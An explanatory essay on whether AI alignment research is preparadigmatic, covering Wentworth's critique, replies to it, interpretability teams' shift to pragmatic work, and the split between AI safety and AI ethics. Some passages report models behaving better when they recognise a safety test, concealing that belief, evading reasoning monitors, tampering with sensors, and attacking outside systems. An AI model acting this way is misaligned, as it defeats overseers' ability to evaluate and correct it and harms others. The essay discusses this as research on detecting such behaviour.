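Both samples drew their papers from work on human feedback, deliberate attempts to make models misbehave, interpretability and robustness. Neither covered agent foundations, the branch that critics most often call vague. Someone could score conceptual posts from 2021 in the same way and record whether anyone outside the author's school has used the ideas since.

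## Does the label dismiss empirical work on AI alignment?

People can use the word "preparadigmatic" to excuse vague theories, and also to dismiss precise experiments. If nobody has worked out what the real problem of alignment is, a critic can say that any experiment on today's models misses it. The lack of a paradigm doesn't justify that criticism by itself, since early electricians' experiments produced the Leyden jar before their field had a paradigm. The critic also has to show that the experiment has no bearing on the more powerful systems that people fear.

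### Looking where the light is

In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), John Wentworth compares most alignment researchers to a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight, because that is where he can see. Wentworth had hoped that alignment would get its first paradigm and then progress much faster, but he wrote that this hope was "basically dead". He did see a paradigm forming, but around easy problems rather than ones that might decide whether humanity survives.

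His main explanation is selection, which he illustrates with two new researchers. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows. After a few months she correctly sees that she is making no progress, and she moves to policy work. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge. He produces some small results, feels that he is making progress and keeps his funding. Other people can easily see Bob's results, though it is very hard to measure whether his work makes humanity safer.

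This effect could be strong. Suppose 20 researchers start on hard problems and 80 on easy ones, and each year half of those on hard problems give up but only a tenth of those on easy ones do. After three years, two or three remain on hard problems and about 58 on easy ones. The share working on hard problems has fallen from 20 percent to about 4 percent, although nobody has decided that those problems matter less.

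Wentworth thinks something similar happens in AI companies. A chief executive who wants to be the first to build advanced AI but needs a safety strategy will prefer the adviser whose theory lets him go ahead.

Selection doesn't explain why newcomers avoid hard problems from the start, so Wentworth adds a psychological account. A third researcher, Carol, notices that a capable system might tamper with the sensors people use to check on it, leaving them no visible failures to learn from. She briefly wonders what to do without reliable sensors, has no idea where to begin, and returns to something easier, telling herself it is still useful progress. Wentworth would rather recruit people with roughly the technical skill of a postdoctoral physicist, who he says tend to see ways to approach such problems, and have them form a mostly separate community.

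This explains how a field could go wrong, but it isn't evidence that alignment has. Wentworth says he is taking that claim as given, refers readers elsewhere for the arguments, and admits that the easy problems could be the right ones. The story about Carol is also hard to test, because he expects anyone who avoids a hard problem to have a rationalisation ready.

Kuhn's account gives Wentworth little support. If a paradigm wins by attracting most of the next generation of researchers, then experiments on current models are winning, and Kuhn recognised no standard higher than the assent of the relevant community. But alignment researchers, as Thomas Kwa noted, want a particular outcome, and they could all agree on a method that fails to produce it. Wentworth can therefore appeal to whether a method produces that outcome, a standard that Kuhn's physicists didn't have.

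### Replies to Wentworth

One objection came from Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who helped to organise ILIAD, the theory conference that Wentworth held up as an example of people tackling the core problems. In the comments on *The Field of AI Alignment*, he parodied the post with a story about a physicist named John, who can either engage carefully with other people's research or write a "provocative dismissal", and chooses the dismissal because he can do it from an armchair. Like Wentworth, Gietelink Oldenziel wants more work on theory, but he thinks that blanket dismissal is unfair to a lot of solid experimental research and makes it harder to win support for theory.

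Leo Gao, who works on interpretability, compared Wentworth to the older language and vision researchers who insisted that neural networks only matched patterns and had made no progress towards real understanding. Those researchers could always name something the networks lacked, but the networks kept improving. Gao agreed that most work on current models avoids the hard parts, but thought it was a mistake to conclude that the whole field was misguided.

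Wentworth answered that every field produces a lot of bad work, but that in alignment the most admired work is bad. He proposed asking whether a result would still matter once researchers had solved the rest of the problem and many other things had changed unpredictably. Gao replied that nobody could have answered this about GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model known for a made-up news story about unicorns, because at the time it could have been a first step towards general intelligence or just an amusement.

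Gao's comparison is a good reason not to write off imperfect work, but it is limited because people who doubted neural networks could watch them improve at translation or labelling photographs, whereas nobody can yet see whether an alignment method works on a system far more capable than people.

The two then found they agreed about interpretability. Wentworth thought most work in this field was also bad, but that its researchers rewarded the right things. He wrote that the field would plausibly be on track to handle the core problems if it had about ten times as long as it seemed to have.

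### The same complaint about theory

Other critics say it is the theorists who have lost touch with the problem. On LessWrong, someone new to agent foundations compared it with the work of Jacques Lacan, a French psychoanalyst who expressed his ideas about the self in graphs and equations. Working through these can be fun and makes a reader feel clever, but they predict little about real people. The newcomer worried that alignment theorists also turn metaphors into mathematics too early. Many of their posts begin with a disclaimer that they are speculative, and the newcomer thought this had become permission to say anything.

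One reader objected that the newcomer was accusing theorists of being both too rigorous and not rigorous enough. Another argued that nobody can experiment on superintelligence before it exists, and that it is better to spend decades developing a way to study what we can't yet observe than to study thoroughly what is already easy to observe. A third agreed that such experiments are impossible but expected that we could learn something about future models from today's, since what people build next depends on what they have already built.

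The most useful contribution came from a commenter who had given a talk on agent foundations in Tokyo. Theorists say that their mathematics applies to any agent, so it should apply to chatbots. Researchers could test whether a chatbot updates its beliefs as one of the theories describes. They could also look inside it for "natural abstractions", the concepts that very different minds should come to share, according to Wentworth's theory. A negative result would also be useful, because it would show where the mathematics doesn't apply. It is fair to expect theorists who dismiss experiments on current models to test their theory on those models now or, if it doesn't cover them, to explain why it will cover later ones.

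### Making something work

*Does your paradigm beget new, good, paradigms?* is a short LessWrong post about how to judge rival approaches. One commenter suggested that people with different theories seldom agree on what a thing is, but can agree that it doesn't work. When someone makes it work, the others have to concede something, whatever they think of that person's ideas. The commenter's point is close to Kwa's view that a paradigm wins by solving problems that supporters of rival paradigms care about.

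The post recommends asking whether an approach will lead to better ones. Its author remembers Wentworth describing his own theory as perhaps three paradigms away from the right one. The author also thinks Wentworth doubted that AI control, which aims to get useful work out of AI systems even if they can't be trusted, would lead to any new paradigm. The question is reasonable, but the answer is a guess about the future, whereas people can check now whether an approach works.

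Another commenter disliked the word "pre-paradigmatic" because people might take it to mean that theorists "just sit around being confused for years". So the label can count against theory as well as experiments.

Training from human feedback is the obvious example of a method that worked. OpenAI's testers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. *What just happened?* (2026), by a researcher who worked at DeepMind and then OpenAI, argues that the method benefited the companies' products far more than it benefited safety. Paul Christiano and others had justified it as a first step towards supervising systems that know more than their supervisors. According to the post, the next step mostly never came.

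The post's author calls the resulting outlook "pragmatic alignment". Its followers accepted almost any argument that building or improving a system would eventually help safety. For example, some argued that companies should use up the easy improvements early so that later progress would be less sudden. The author objects that people applied this argument to whichever kind of progress they wanted to speed up, until hardly anything remained that could slow progress.

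This differs from Wentworth's criticism. He thinks researchers chose easy problems, while the post's author thinks many chose work that was also valuable to their employers, and admits to joining OpenAI partly for prestige. Much of the evidence is one person's recollection, and Christiano has argued that human feedback mattered little to ChatGPT's success. But the history shows that making something work does little to settle a dispute if the rival schools cared more about a different problem.

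### Interpretability as a test case

Interpretability is a good test of Wentworth's account because he had exempted it and two leading teams have since changed direction. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had moved away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer networks and would work directly on problems that matter for safety, measuring its progress by experiment. Lindsey (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The team had long wanted to understand networks fully by breaking them down into parts that people can interpret. It now concentrates on work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, partly because a complete account has proved difficult.

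In a talk called *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda of the DeepMind team named Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an influence. The model had scored 0 percent on a test for misaligned behaviour, which looked suspiciously good. Researchers found a pattern of internal activity associated with recognising a test. When they subtracted it, the score rose to 8 percent, according to *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review of the DeepMind plan.

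Newer tools put a model's internal activity into words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an internal state in text and another to rebuild the state from the text alone. If the rebuilt state is close to the original, the text must have carried much of the information. When they used the tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. The training doesn't directly reward true descriptions, so the team checked these findings with other methods. Anthropic now builds monitors on such tools, though Lindsey's team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

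Someone who sees a paradigm forming here can point out that, within about a year, teams at two rival companies adopted much the same standard for judging a tool, which is whether it helps people find behaviour they would otherwise miss. Most schools of alignment worry about hidden aims, so a tool that succeeded would impress people who agree on little else. Lindsey also gives reasons unrelated to ease. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who monitor a model by reading its reasoning may catch less. Anthropic has also had to investigate real attacks by its own models on outside systems.

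Wentworth's account fits the same events. The teams gave up a hard goal for work that shows results within months, and both belong to companies that need such results to release their products. Interpretability results may also come too easily. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, report that several popular methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random settings, which have learned nothing. The title refers to a 2009 study in which the usual analysis of brain scans found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. The salmon result came from a statistical mistake that researchers know how to avoid, so the comparison is a reason to improve interpretability methods rather than abandon them.

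*Balancing Rigor and Utility* supports DeepMind's decision but identifies a more serious gap. The team uses practical tasks as stand-ins for the real goal but never explains how researchers would notice that a task had stopped tracking that goal. In *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026) argues that interpretability also still lacks a clear account of what a circuit is, although circuits, the groups of connected units that carry out a task, are among the main things its researchers look for.

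It also matters whether the old goal was out of reach. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) argues that it wasn't. Nick Cammarata helped start this research at OpenAI and now works at the startup Goodfire. His early evidence that networks pack unrelated ideas together included a neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. He now thinks he misread that neuron, because cat faces and car fronts contain the same V shape. In a preliminary audit of a large language model, he estimated that about 90 percent of neurons had one main function, counting their positive and negative responses separately. He thinks researchers can therefore study networks directly and do "rapid normal science" on them.

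Others doubt this. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, says that Chris Potts of Stanford considered the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of the best models. If Cammarata is right, the teams gave up too early. But he and Hilton could both be right, because knowing what most neurons respond to is far from knowing how a model reaches a decision.

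Wentworth can't easily condemn the change of direction. He thought interpretability needed far longer than the field seemed to have, and he accepts that people who are short of time should use whatever understanding they have. A team that expects powerful systems soon is following that advice. He could fairly answer that the companies created the deadline by building so fast, but that doesn't help their interpretability researchers decide what to do in the meantime.

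His question about whether results generalise is more helpful, because researchers could partly answer it. They could test a monitor built for one generation of models, unchanged, on the next, including models that another team has trained to hide an aim. If the monitor kept working, that would look like the start of a paradigm. If each new model needed a new monitor, and the old ones failed without anyone noticing, Wentworth's reading would be better. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have made a start by showing that AI agents with their tool beat agents without it at investigating a deliberately misaligned model, though they were testing their own tool.

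### Who gets left out

Wentworth and most of his critics assume that the main danger is a powerful AI system with the wrong aims. Researchers in AI ethics mostly study harms that AI already causes, such as discriminatory decisions, and many of them work outside the alignment field.

In "AI Safety for Everyone" (2025), Bálint Gyevnár and Atoosa Kasirzadeh reviewed several hundred papers, most of them peer-reviewed, and found a great deal of safety work on present systems, such as making them harder to fool with hostile inputs. They warned that tying AI safety to human extinction excludes people who work on safety for other reasons and misleads the public about the field. It may also turn people who doubt the extreme scenarios against safety measures in general. A broad definition of AI safety avoids these problems, but it can hide a real disagreement, because a system that is hard to fool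 might still have aims its makers didn't intend.

Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller measured the separation between AI safety and AI ethics in "Mind the Gap!" (2025). They mapped co-authorship across 6,442 papers in the two fields, drawn from twelve machine learning and language processing conferences between 2020 and 2025. More than 80 percent of collaborations stayed within one field. About 5 percent of the papers accounted for more than 85 percent of the links between the fields, so contact depends on a small number of people.

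If the fields were equally large and researchers chose co-authors at random, about half of the collaborations would stay within one field, so 80 percent shows a marked separation. But people usually write with colleagues who share their training, and other neighbouring specialities might be similarly separated. The figures can't show whether anyone kept anyone else out. They also leave out most work on agent foundations, whose researchers often publish on forums instead of at conferences.

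Gieryn's three uses of boundary-work (expansion, monopolisation and the protection of autonomy) help to identify where people have drawn the line deliberately. Anthropic's first paper was a case of expansion, because it presented building a "helpful, honest, and harmless" assistant as alignment research. In the company's later work, "harmless" came to cover biased and offensive output, which ethics researchers already studied. *What just happened?* argues for moving the line back, and complains that half of the six kinds of harm in one Anthropic paper were ideological. An ethics researcher could answer that a system harms people when it treats them worse because of their race, whatever anyone's politics.

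Some ethics researchers have expanded in the other direction. A 2023 open letter called for a pause in training the most powerful models, partly because people might lose control of them. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and their co-authors replied that the harms come from what companies are doing now, not from imagined powerful minds. On that view, studying how companies behave covers the whole subject of AI risk, which leaves little for alignment researchers to do.

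Wentworth was monopolising when he wrote that typical science graduates lack the skill to make progress on the core problems. Gebru and Émile Torres did something similar in 2024 when they traced the pursuit of human-level AI to a group of ideologies with roots in eugenics. Both claims concern who is fit to speak on the subject. Even if both were true, they wouldn't show whether a particular experiment is informative or a particular danger is real.

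Both camps also protect their autonomy. One defender of alignment theory argued that theorists need to work for years without publishable results, noting that Einstein took about ten years to get from his first idea to special relativity. Gebru left Google after a dispute over a paper on the dangers of language models, then founded an institute independent of technology companies. Her reason for wanting autonomy is easier to assess, because outsiders can find out who pays for research and compare the results, while funders can't tell in advance which theorist will make a breakthrough like Einstein's.

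The two camps share at least one problem. A model that behaves better when it recognises a safety test might also behave better when it recognises a test for racial bias, and an auditor would then approve a system that discriminates in ordinary use. Interpretability researchers could look for this behaviour with the method they used on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and ethics researchers know which decisions to test.
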